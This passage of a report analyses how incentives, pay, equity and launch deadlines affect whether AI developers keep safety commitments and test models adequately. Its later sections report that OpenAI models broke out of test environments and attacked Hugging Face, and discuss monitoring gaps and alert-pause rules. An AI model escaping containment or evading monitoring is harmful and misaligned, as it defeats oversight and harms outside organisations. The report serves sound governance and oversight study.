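An assessor inside the company could fill in most of the gaps. An outsider can say very little about the third column, which matters most for judging incentives. If OpenAI judged its head of research mainly on the next model, he had a reason to favor the people training it. His incentives would explain the refusals less well if OpenAI also judged him on whether the Superalignment team got its share.

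The table shows how the company could miss the target without anyone deciding to break the promise. Suppose the safety team asks for 0.5% of the July 2023 chips for one month, which is about 0.04 units, or 0.2% of the whole promise on the smaller readings. A product team wants the same chips for a launch in three weeks. An executive who turns the safety team down withholds very little of the four-year total, and can sincerely expect to make up the difference later. The same is true of the next request. No single refusal is a breach, and nobody can keep a running total because nobody has agreed how to calculate the 20%.

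This could be too generous to OpenAI. The same few executives apparently refused many requests, and they must have noticed the pattern. They may have deliberately decided that the research was not worth the chips. Leike and Sutskever wrote the vague wording themselves and had good reason to want a firm promise, so it was probably not a trick against the team. More likely, they didn't expect to need a firm promise while Sutskever, the chief scientist, was leading the team.

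### Scoring sixteen companies

Most assessors have to work from outside, using public documents. The most thorough such assessment, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored all sixteen signatories to the 2023 White House commitments: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

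Wang and colleagues began much as the tracing procedure does, by breaking eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company includes AI systems in its bug bounty program (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a point only if documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. The two scorers agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group settled the remaining cases. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half, so 76% is only moderately good. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

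The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average was 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir, which does not appear to build frontier models, is counted as 0%, as in Wang and colleagues' summary, or as 100%, as in their detailed results. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%) and on testing their models by attacking them (35%). They scored highest on labeling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but half the companies make no such content and received full marks automatically.

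Every company reported what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, and we would expect it from Kerr's observation about rewards, because a list of capabilities is also an advertisement. Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which doesn't obviously increase sales.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Nor does a high score prove much about what happens inside a company. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research because it had published its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Kahn's article had come out seven months before the cut-off date, but it could not have affected the result because the scoring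 rules excluded news reports. Wang and colleagues chose this rule so that each company would control its own score. The rule is fair to the companies, but it means the scores partly measure how well a company documents what it does.

### Which wordings an outsider can check

A promise to publish something is the easiest kind to check. Anyone can find out in an afternoon which Seoul signatories have published a framework, although counting the frameworks doesn't measure whether they are any good. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories it lists had published one.

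Some promises are precise enough to check, but only with access to the company's records. For example, the White House commitments include giving access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it. An auditor could check this by comparing the company's access list with its job descriptions.

Full access would not show whether a company had met commitments such as "protect children" or "empowering trust and safety teams", because nobody has agreed what would count as success. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. They recommend that every commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show the company has met it.

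A share of computing power can pass this test if the company states what it is a share of and over what period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports one such figure, for 13–20 July 2026. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company also says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its figures. This one-week measurement is not a promise, and it depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work, but an evaluator with access could recalculate it.

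Such figures are easy to confuse without their denominators. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. The number matches the 2023 promise by coincidence. If the system covered a tenth of the company's computing, the added compute would be 2% of the total, and it would go to monitoring current systems instead of to research on superintelligence.

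A firmer version of the 2023 promise might have read: "In every quarter until June 2027, the Superalignment team can use at least 20% of the chips we had secured on 5 July 2023, and the vice president of research will report the figure to the board." McGrew would then have known that he had to explain the shortfall, and Leike could have pointed to a breach after three months. But OpenAI would have had less flexibility, which mattered because nobody knew in 2023 how much computing power the research could put to good use.

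Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its chips among safety research, customers and research on more capable models. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, the developer loses little by committing before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also makes models more capable. In the baseline case, if the developer takes safety compute from customers, it should also do so early, which is a reason not to leave most of a promise to its last year. These results depend on Gan's assumptions, but they raise a practical question that OpenAI's announcement left open: whether the chips would come from customers or from other researchers.

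A firm number can also lead to the kind of narrow compliance Kerr described. An executive who must report 20% every quarter could hand over the oldest chips first, so the promise should specify the type of hardware as well as the share.

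## Checking what pay and promotion reward

An outsider can name some of the executives who refused OpenAI's Superalignment team its chips, but can't tell what OpenAI rewarded them for. An assessor with access to a developer's records can find out. For each person whose choices affect a safety commitment, the assessor needs to know how much of their pay is equity, when it vests, when they can sell it, what earns them a bonus, and what they must show to be promoted. Journalists have published a good deal about equity at AI developers but far less about bonuses and promotion, which probably matter more for most local decisions.

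### How much of the pay is equity

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) takes the figure from The Wall Street Journal and compares it with about $250,000, adjusted for inflation, at Google before it went public. Many OpenAI salaries start above $200,000. An employee with a $300,000 salary and average stock pay would get 83% of their pay in equity.

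The most sought-after researchers receive several times the average, so the typical employee probably receives less than $1.5 million. An assessor should ask for the median pay of the people who test the models and compare it with the median for those who build and sell them.

A much larger figure from Anthropic measures the value of employees' equity instead. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put the average holding at about $44 million. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts staff options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) on about 1.77 billion shares and restricted stock units (shares promised to people who stay long enough) for another 1.03 billion. At $83 a share, it puts the total at $232.5 billion,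 or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees.

OpenAI's $1.5 million is one year's pay, while Anthropic's $44 million is the value of awards that built up over several years as the company grew. The options let staff buy shares for $2.91 on average. Individual holdings also vary widely. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, so a recent hire could easily have a small fraction of the $44 million average.

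*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that cost per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a salary of only $654,167 in 2025, so most of the $1.2 million is probably stock. A total like this is of little use for judging incentives until the company splits it into salary, bonus and equity.

Google and Meta also pay their staff partly in shares, but the value of those shares depends heavily on advertising. A one-month launch delay would probably affect the wealth of an evaluator at Google DeepMind less than that of an evaluator at OpenAI, which sells little besides AI.

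### When equity vests and when staff can sell it

New employees usually have to stay 12 months before any of their equity vests. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) quotes The Wall Street Journal's report that the change should encourage new staff to "take risks without fear of being let go" before receiving any equity. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly made a similar change the same year.

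OpenAI may only have meant research projects that could fail when it talked about encouraging risks, though the phrase sounds alarming at a company that handles dangerous models. The change also helps people who object to a launch. An evaluator fired in her tenth month for demanding more tests would now keep the equity she had earned so far, whereas under the 12-month rule she would have left with none.

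Most employees still have a lot of unvested equity. None of Anthropic's restricted stock units had met their length-of-service condition when the company listed on 19 November. They were worth about $85 billion at the listing price, or $16 million per employee on average. A manager who can dismiss an employee before her units vest therefore has considerable power over her, even if he never mentions the money.

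OpenAI has arranged sales in which its staff sold $1.5 billion of vested shares in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. OpenAI bought the August shares itself, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Anthropic's staff sale earlier that year was smaller than investors had hoped, possibly because some employees expected a better price after the listing.

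A listing replaces these occasional sales with scheduled dates for selling. Existing shareholders normally agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell. Under Anthropic's terms, Fore reports, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists further dates on which existing shareholders, including some outside the company, can sell: 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February.

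An assessor can compare these dates with the launch calendar. Someone who plans to sell shares on 5 January has much more reason to worry about bad news in December than someone who plans to hold them for ten years.

According to *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025), OpenAI was preparing a share sale when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Sam Altman had privately said he expected a price far above the $274 a share of the previous funding round. Between that round and the October sale, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed the same, an employee's $3 million in stock became $5 million. There is no public evidence that the sale affected GPT-5's safety tests, but anyone who planned to sell that autumn had a strong reason to want a successful launch.

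### What a delay costs a shareholder

Suppose the head of product at Heron's developer holds $3 million in equity. Two more weeks of testing would lower the company's value by 2%, costing him $60,000. Launching on time would raise the chance of a serious incident by five percentage points, and such an incident would lower the company's value by 10%, costing him $300,000. The expected cost to him of the added risk is therefore $15,000, so he would be $45,000 better off if Heron launched on time.

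The result depends on how badly an incident would hurt the company:

| Fall in the company's value after an incident | Expected cost to him of the added risk | Cost to him of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 100% | $150,000 | $60,000 |

If an incident would destroy the company, his shares give him a good reason to delay. President Trump had this case in mind when he told reporters that the companies themselves were at stake. Equity protects much less against incidents that a company would survive.

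These figures include harm to outsiders only where lawsuits or lost customers make the company pay for it. If the same percentages are applied to the whole of OpenAI, at its August 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the delay would cost shareholders about $17 billion and the added risk about $4.3 billion. For shareholders and outsiders combined, delay becomes the better choice once an incident would do more than about $256 billion of uncompensated harm, because 5% of that harm equals the roughly $13 billion difference. Shareholders would still be better off launching, however large the uncompensated harm to others.

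Timing can widen the gap. If he launches now and sells 45% of his shares before an incident a year later, he bears only 55% of the loss, and his expected cost falls from $15,000 to $8,250. But a delay costs him nothing if the share price recovers before he sells.

These sums apply to very few people, because hardly any employee can move the company's valuation. If an evaluation lead with the same $3 million asks for more testing, and her request has a one-in-a-hundred chance of changing the decision, the $60,000 becomes $600 and the $15,000 becomes $150. Launching still looks better for her shares, but by an amount she would hardly notice. She couldn't easily see a delay's effect on the share price either. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 the next, a 21% fall that would have hidden a 2% change.

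The argument also fails for at least one person with the power to delay a launch. In February 2026, Fore reported that Altman owned no equity in OpenAI and had earned a salary of $76,001 in 2024. His wealth, which Forbes put at $3.1 billion, came partly from investments in other companies. If he launched a model too early, owning shares in OpenAI can't have been the reason. He could still have wanted the company to win, or to please the investors and staff who held shares.

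Anthropic says a trust whose trustees are "financially disinterested" generally has the authority to elect a majority of its board. An assessor should find out how much these trustees hear about a launch before it happens, since their independence has little effect on decisions they never hear about.

### What earns a bonus

The day before GPT-5's launch, Altman announced a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 people, roughly a third of OpenAI's staff. Gülen reports that the most sought-after researchers were to receive several million dollars each and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. Despite the timing, the award seems intended to retain staff rather than reward the launch. Altman explained it by "movement in the market" for AI talent, and Meta had recently hired several of OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI was also to pay it quarterly over two years, which gives people a reason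 to stay. Researchers and engineers working on safety were eligible, as were those in applied engineering and scaling.

Gülen's account is second-hand and OpenAI declined to comment on it, but if it is right, the award didn't favor launching over testing. It may still have made safety staff more cautious about objecting. Someone with seven quarterly payments to come has a reason to avoid conflict with her manager, at least if the payments stop when she leaves. Recipients could also choose between stock and cash, and an evaluator who takes cash gains nothing from a higher share price.

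An assessor can tell a launch bonus from a retention award by asking whether the same people would have received the same money if the launch had slipped by a month for a good safety reason. The answer should be in the written terms. If the terms let a manager decide, the assessor can check how an earlier delay affected bonuses.

Executives' pay needs the same check, and Anthropic and SpaceX pay their executives very differently. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays all seven cofounders equally. Dario and Daniela Amodei's restricted stock units vest quarterly over several years, provided they stay. A cofounder who pushes for more launches therefore earns no more than the other six, though all seven gain from a higher share price. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but the pledges aren't legally binding,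 and a donor may want a high share price as much as anyone because it lets them give more.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Musk two awards totaling 1.3 billion restricted shares before it listed in June 2026. Both depend on SpaceX reaching set market values. One also requires a human colony on Mars, and the other requires data centers in space. None of the conditions Gerut describes concerns the safety of xAI's models, so a safety failure at xAI would reduce Musk's awards only if it kept SpaceX's market value below the required levels.

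### What promotion requires

Promotion is a stronger incentive than equity for most employees because it depends on their own work. Suppose a promotion would bring Heron's evaluation lead an extra $80,000 in salary over the next year and a new equity grant of $500,000. If asking for a delay lowers her chance of promotion from 50% to 40%, her expected loss is $58,000, almost a hundred times the $600 she could expect to lose through the share price.

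No large AI developer's promotion records are public, so the nearest evidence comes from other companies. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. All of them used generative AI in their work or built it into products. One interviewee, Jae (a pseudonym), wanted a promotion but couldn't get a product approved for release, and said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". Another said managers have to tell staff how they will measure them, because otherwise everyone looks at growth and speed targets.

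In the survey, 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, while 77% said it was unclear what responsible use meant and 46% lacked resources or tools. A developer that rewarded safety work without defining good safety work might therefore get disappointing results. Some people also assumed that ensuring responsible use was someone else's job. One interviewee, Peter, said he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool he used, much as Heron's reviewers relied on each other.

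Smith and colleagues compared what people did with the conditions they reported at work. Where incentives were clear, respondents were more likely to report six of the eight practices, and the link was strongest for demanding group efforts such as audits. Incentives had no statistically significant link with protecting private data or documenting models, which one person can do with little effort. The multitask model predicts this pattern, since demanding actions take more time from work that is rewarded. The researchers classed delaying a product as one of the demanding actions that need support from the organization.

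Leadership commitment and written policies were also associated with all eight practices. The study's largest odds ratio, 14.4, was for the association between having a policy on generative AI and testing models by attacking them. An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the two probabilities. If 5% of people without a policy ran such tests, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43% of people with a policy did, which is less than nine times the rate.

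The survey can't show that incentives caused any of this, because the same people reported both their working conditions and their own good behavior, and a company that cares about safety may provide incentives, policies and audits all at once. Only about half of the respondents were product managers in the strict sense, and only a fifth worked in information technology. The interviews are more relevant to AI developers, since 80% of the interviewees worked in tech. Jae's complaint is a good reason to check a developer's promotions, but it is one person's account and can't replace that check.

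An assessor inside a developer can start by reading the written criteria for promotion, then the cases managers made for people in the last two rounds. For each successful candidate, the assessor notes whether the main achievement was a launch, a better score on a team metric, a safety result, or something else. The criteria may list "responsible judgment" among ten qualities even though every successful case opens with a launch.

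The reviews and promotions of people whose work delayed or scaled back a launch can help show what a company rewards. If an evaluator found a serious fault and the company delayed a model to fix it, did her manager count this in her favor at her next review? A single case proves little, because she might have missed promotion for unrelated reasons. But if no one at a large developer has ever been promoted partly for work that held back a launch, employees have probably noticed.

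The assessor should also ask who writes the performance reviews. If the head of product comments on the evaluation lead's performance, she has a reason to keep him happy, even when her written targets concern only the quality of her tests.

### How equity can buy silence

Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, and those who signed were forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

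Many people would not have expected this risk when they took the job. OpenAI's documents also let it exclude former employees from its share sales. In a private company, the threat of exclusion can be nearly as strong as the threat of cancellation, because someone who can't take part may have no practical way to sell their shares.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual.

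A threat like this can work even if the company never carries it out, so the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no complaints. The anonymous sources who told Kahn that month about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips still feared losing their vested equity.

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that some people will give up equity to leave. Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic after four months over concerns about AI safety. Anthropic required six months of service before any equity vested, so he received none. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He would not have had to wait for his first shares under the rule OpenAI had adopted nine months earlier.

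Giving up the shares makes it harder to dismiss Coxon's warning as a way of promoting Anthropic. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, although he criticized that company too. He reported no broken safety commitment, and told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future.

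*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building. Both posted while Anthropic was preparing its listing.

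So some employees speak up despite the prospect of a large payout. But Hubinger and Marks were discussing dangers that Anthropic's leaders also discuss in public, and an employee who reports that her team skipped a test takes a greater personal risk. People who keep quiet to protect their equity are also much harder to count than people who resign, so a few resignations are weak evidence of how common silence is.

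An assessor can check whether a developer uses equity to discourage people from speaking out. The agreements that recent leavers signed will show whether they promised not to criticize the company, and the terms of the equity plan will show whether the company can cancel vested shares or exclude former staff from share sales. The assessor should read all the documents behind the plan, because OpenAI's power over vested equity came partly from the founding documents of the company that held its employees' shares, where few departing employees would have looked.

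## Checking whether launch dates shorten safety review

The effect of launch dates on safety review is easier to check than the effect of pay or promotions. A developer normally has a project plan, revisions to it and a log of when each test ran, so an assessor can count how many days were cut from testing and find out who approved the cut. An assessor who reads pay terms and promotion cases still has to guess how they influenced a particular decision. Most of the public evidence on launch dates concerns OpenAI, partly because so many of its employees have talked to reporters.

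### Why testing loses the days

Heron's testers got 11 days instead of 21 because the company set the launch date before anyone knew when the model would be ready. By the time post-training overran, the training lead had already used the other ten days, and testing was the largest block of time left in the plan.

Delays like this don't average out over several models. If training finishes a week late, the testers lose a week, but if it finishes a week early, they probably get no extra time. The training lead is likely to use the week to improve the model, because a better benchmark score counts in the next performance review.

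As the launch date approaches, the burden of proof also shifts to whoever wants to delay. In January, anyone who wanted to launch Heron on 14 April would have had to argue that it could be ready by then. By 10 April, the sales team has made promises and the conference speakers have written their talks, so a colleague who wants to wait has to show that something is wrong. Morton Thiokol's engineers were in much the same position on the evening before the Challenger launch. Shorter tests make a problem harder to show because they produce less evidence.

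### What a lost week costs

Suppose Heron has a dangerous fault that appears on average once every ten days of testing and is equally likely to appear on any day. The chance that it appears at least once in t days is 1 − e^(−t/10). Suppose also that a repair takes five days and the launch date is fixed, so the testers must find the fault at least five days before testing ends.

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of finding it in time to repair it |
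|---|---|---|
| 21 | 88% | 80% |
| 11 | 67% | 45% |
| 7 | 50% | 18% |

Cutting the tests from 21 days to seven lowers the chance of finding the fault by less than half, but lowers the chance of fixing it in time by more than three quarters. With only a week of testing, the team is more likely to find the fault too late than in time, and then someone has to ask for a delay after all.

A model may also have more than one fault. If Heron has three independent faults of this kind, 21 days of testing has a 68% chance of finding all three, compared with 13% for seven days.

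With the same numbers, the burden of proof determines whether shortening the tests changes the launch decision. Suppose the advisory group puts the chance that Heron has the fault at 30% before any testing. If 21 days of tests find nothing, the chance falls to 5%. If seven days find nothing, it falls only to 18%. A group that refuses to launch above 10% would approve Heron after 21 days without a finding, but not after seven. A group that launches unless someone shows that the fault is more likely than not would approve Heron in both cases, and would have approved it with no tests at all, since 30% is below half.

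All this simplifies by treating every day of testing as equal. Testers usually find the easy faults first, and a team with better tools can do more in a day.

### GPT-4o's single week

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, the launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new framework for catastrophic risks, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

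OpenAI had a better defense than that quotation suggests. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough, although the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", that it had held back some audio and visual features for further work, and that it would allow more time in future.

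The fallback plan was a good idea because OpenAI could have acted on a bad result without canceling the launch. But it did not improve the chance of finding a fault, since the result still had to appear within the week and the team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to expect little time for analyzing it.

Both sides accept that the launch date was set before the tests and that the tests took one week. They disagree about whether a week was enough, and the article doesn't include enough information to settle the question. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so there may have been little for the team to find. But the team member who defended the tests also said that his colleagues' verdict was "Let's not do it again" once the tests were over.

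GPT-4o may not have been the first case. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He resigned before the GPT-4o tests, so he must have been talking about earlier tests.

### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers (TechBriefly, 2025). They said that the company had allowed six months to examine GPT-4 before its release, and that testers found some worrying abilities only after two months.

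If a fault shows up on average once in 60 days of testing, six months of tests would find it about 95% of the time, but a week would find it only 11% of the time. One discovery after two months can't establish a rate, and testers who have already found a dangerous ability in GPT-4 know to look for it in the next model. Still, a one-week test would probably have missed the GPT-4 discovery.

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a source who had worked on testing o3, a model that OpenAI was about to launch. The source explained, "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". The article also says that some testers might get less than a week with o3.

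OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Automation could fully make up for the shorter time when the problem is one that someone has already thought of and turned into a test. If it triples the rate at which tests expose such a fault, seven days of testing are as likely to find it as 21 days were before. But automation helps less with surprising abilities, such as those that took two months to emerge in GPT-4.

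An assessor can test OpenAI's claim by training a few known faults into a copy of a model without telling the testers. If the new seven-day process finds as many of them as the old one did, OpenAI is right. It would also help to know how long the internal tests ran, because an outside tester who gets four days may not know what the company's own staff did in the month before.

### Safety reports that come late

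People outside a company rarely see its test log, but they can compare a model's launch date with the date of its safety report (often called a system card or model card). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Before the card came out, Google's head of product for Gemini said the release was experimental and the company had already tested the model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one in August. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, a competitor, called launching without a report reckless, while Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its report on GPT-4o about three months after launch.

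A late report is weak evidence that testing was cut short. The team may have finished testing on time and written up the results slowly, since few customers wait for a system card. A late report does show that the company was willing to launch before outsiders could check its work. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The law may lead companies to publish earlier, but they could comply by writing the reports in a hurry.

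### The emails about monitoring

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the opening of the article, which Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months after the emails, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organizations.

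Before anything had gone wrong, the executives reportedly gave the schedule as their reason, in an exchange that reporters saw. In the other cases, reporters had to infer the launch date's influence from the timing or from what employees thought. This case is therefore the best public evidence that a date outweighed a specific warning. The reporting is less firm on what happened next, because the claim that OpenAI added no security measures comes from the employees themselves, who spoke anonymously and without permission.

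凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the article, includes a reply from OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. He said that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He added that it was improving its practices, recognized that it had to do so faster, and had slowed some of its development work. In the remarks the Chinese article reports, he doesn't deny the exchange with the two employees.

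Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had also partly conceded the employees' point about monitoring. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It had since paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Nobody has reported how long the employees' proposals would have taken, so it isn't possible to say whether acting on their warning would have taken less time than those delays.

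The calculation about lost days doesn't fully cover the concern in the emails, because the two employees were asking for better monitoring of the tests. If a model can do damage while staff are testing it, three weeks of badly monitored tests are more dangerous than one week. An assessor who counts only test days would miss this risk, so assessors should also ask what preparations the team skipped to start on time.

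Launch pressure may not explain all of OpenAI's slowness either. According to 凤凰网, outside researchers who reported security flaws to the company also faced delay or disbelief. One of them, Patrick Wardle, said his team's report about access to users' chats sat untouched until he contacted friends at OpenAI. No launch seems to have depended on that report. The staff who would have read it may have been busy with a launch, or OpenAI may have been bad at handling warnings.

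### The test that staff allowed to continue

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity during a test, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* cites the company's technical report for this and adds that an internal team had noticed related behavior a month earlier. OpenAI conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

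The July attack isn't clearly a case of launch pressure, because Axios' account of it doesn't mention a launch. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was close to release at the time. But the other model, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. It had no launch date to be rushed for, though its testers may have been short of time because of other models. The on-call staff may also just have misjudged the alert.

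They also could see the drawbacks of stopping a test more easily than the risk of continuing. Stopping wastes hours of expensive computing and annoys colleagues, and most alerts are false. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and an incident would cost $20 million. Staff should then pause whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.25% ($50,000 divided by $20 million). Pausing would be right even if 99% of alerts were false, so "it's probably a false alarm" is a poor reason to continue.

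OpenAI's new rule follows this reasoning. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the burden of proof is now on the people who want to continue.

The rule depends on people following it, and the only reported test so far is discouraging. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese retelling of an essay by a former OpenAI employee, says that after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, another training run continued for two and a half hours after an alert, five times the limit, before someone stopped it by hand. An assessor could check the timing against OpenAI's logs, which should also show whether the rule covers that type of alert.

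### Robinson's essay

David Robinson wrote that essay, which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, to explain why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had led the company's safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to 华尔街见闻. He therefore knew better than almost anyone what the company had promised and what it did before each launch.

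His main complaint was about pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he thought a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take enough care. According to 华尔街见闻, he also wrote that the sprinting left staff few opportunities to consider major changes. This problem is different from shortened testing, because each launch might get just enough testing while nobody ever has a free month to rebuild the testing system.

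Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where backups and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that he knew of no colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of running reactors or keeping aircraft safe.

OpenAI responded that it is tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it is making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. This answers some of his worries about security but not his worry about the pace of launches.

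Robinson is a named witness with long experience, so his essay carries more weight than most of the anonymous accounts. But his judgment is general, and in the published quotations he doesn't name a test that the company cut short or a launch that should have waited. He also criticizes individuals less than the New York Times' sources do. If he is right, OpenAI could replace the executives who answered those emails and still have the same problem.

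### The case for deadlines and gradual release

Testing could continue indefinitely, so every developer has to stop at some point. In the example of a fault that shows up once in ten days, extending tests from seven days to 21 raises the chance of finding it by 37 percentage points, while another 21 days add only 11. Those extra three weeks also keep customers waiting, and they may go on using an older model with weaker safeguards than the new one.

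Dates also help the testers. OpenAI could rehearse the GPT-4o tests and book evaluators in several cities only because it knew roughly when the model would arrive. Outside experts have other jobs and may not be available if a developer tells them to be ready "when training finishes". These benefits don't require keeping the same launch date when training is late. A company could set a date for the start of testing and launch a fixed number of days after testing begins.

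OpenAI argues that it learns from releasing models step by step, which it calls iterative deployment. Users try things that testers never think of, and there are far more of them. If ten testers run into a fault once in ten days, a thousand early customers who use the model just as intensively will run into it about ten times a day. A company can also limit who gets access first. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns.

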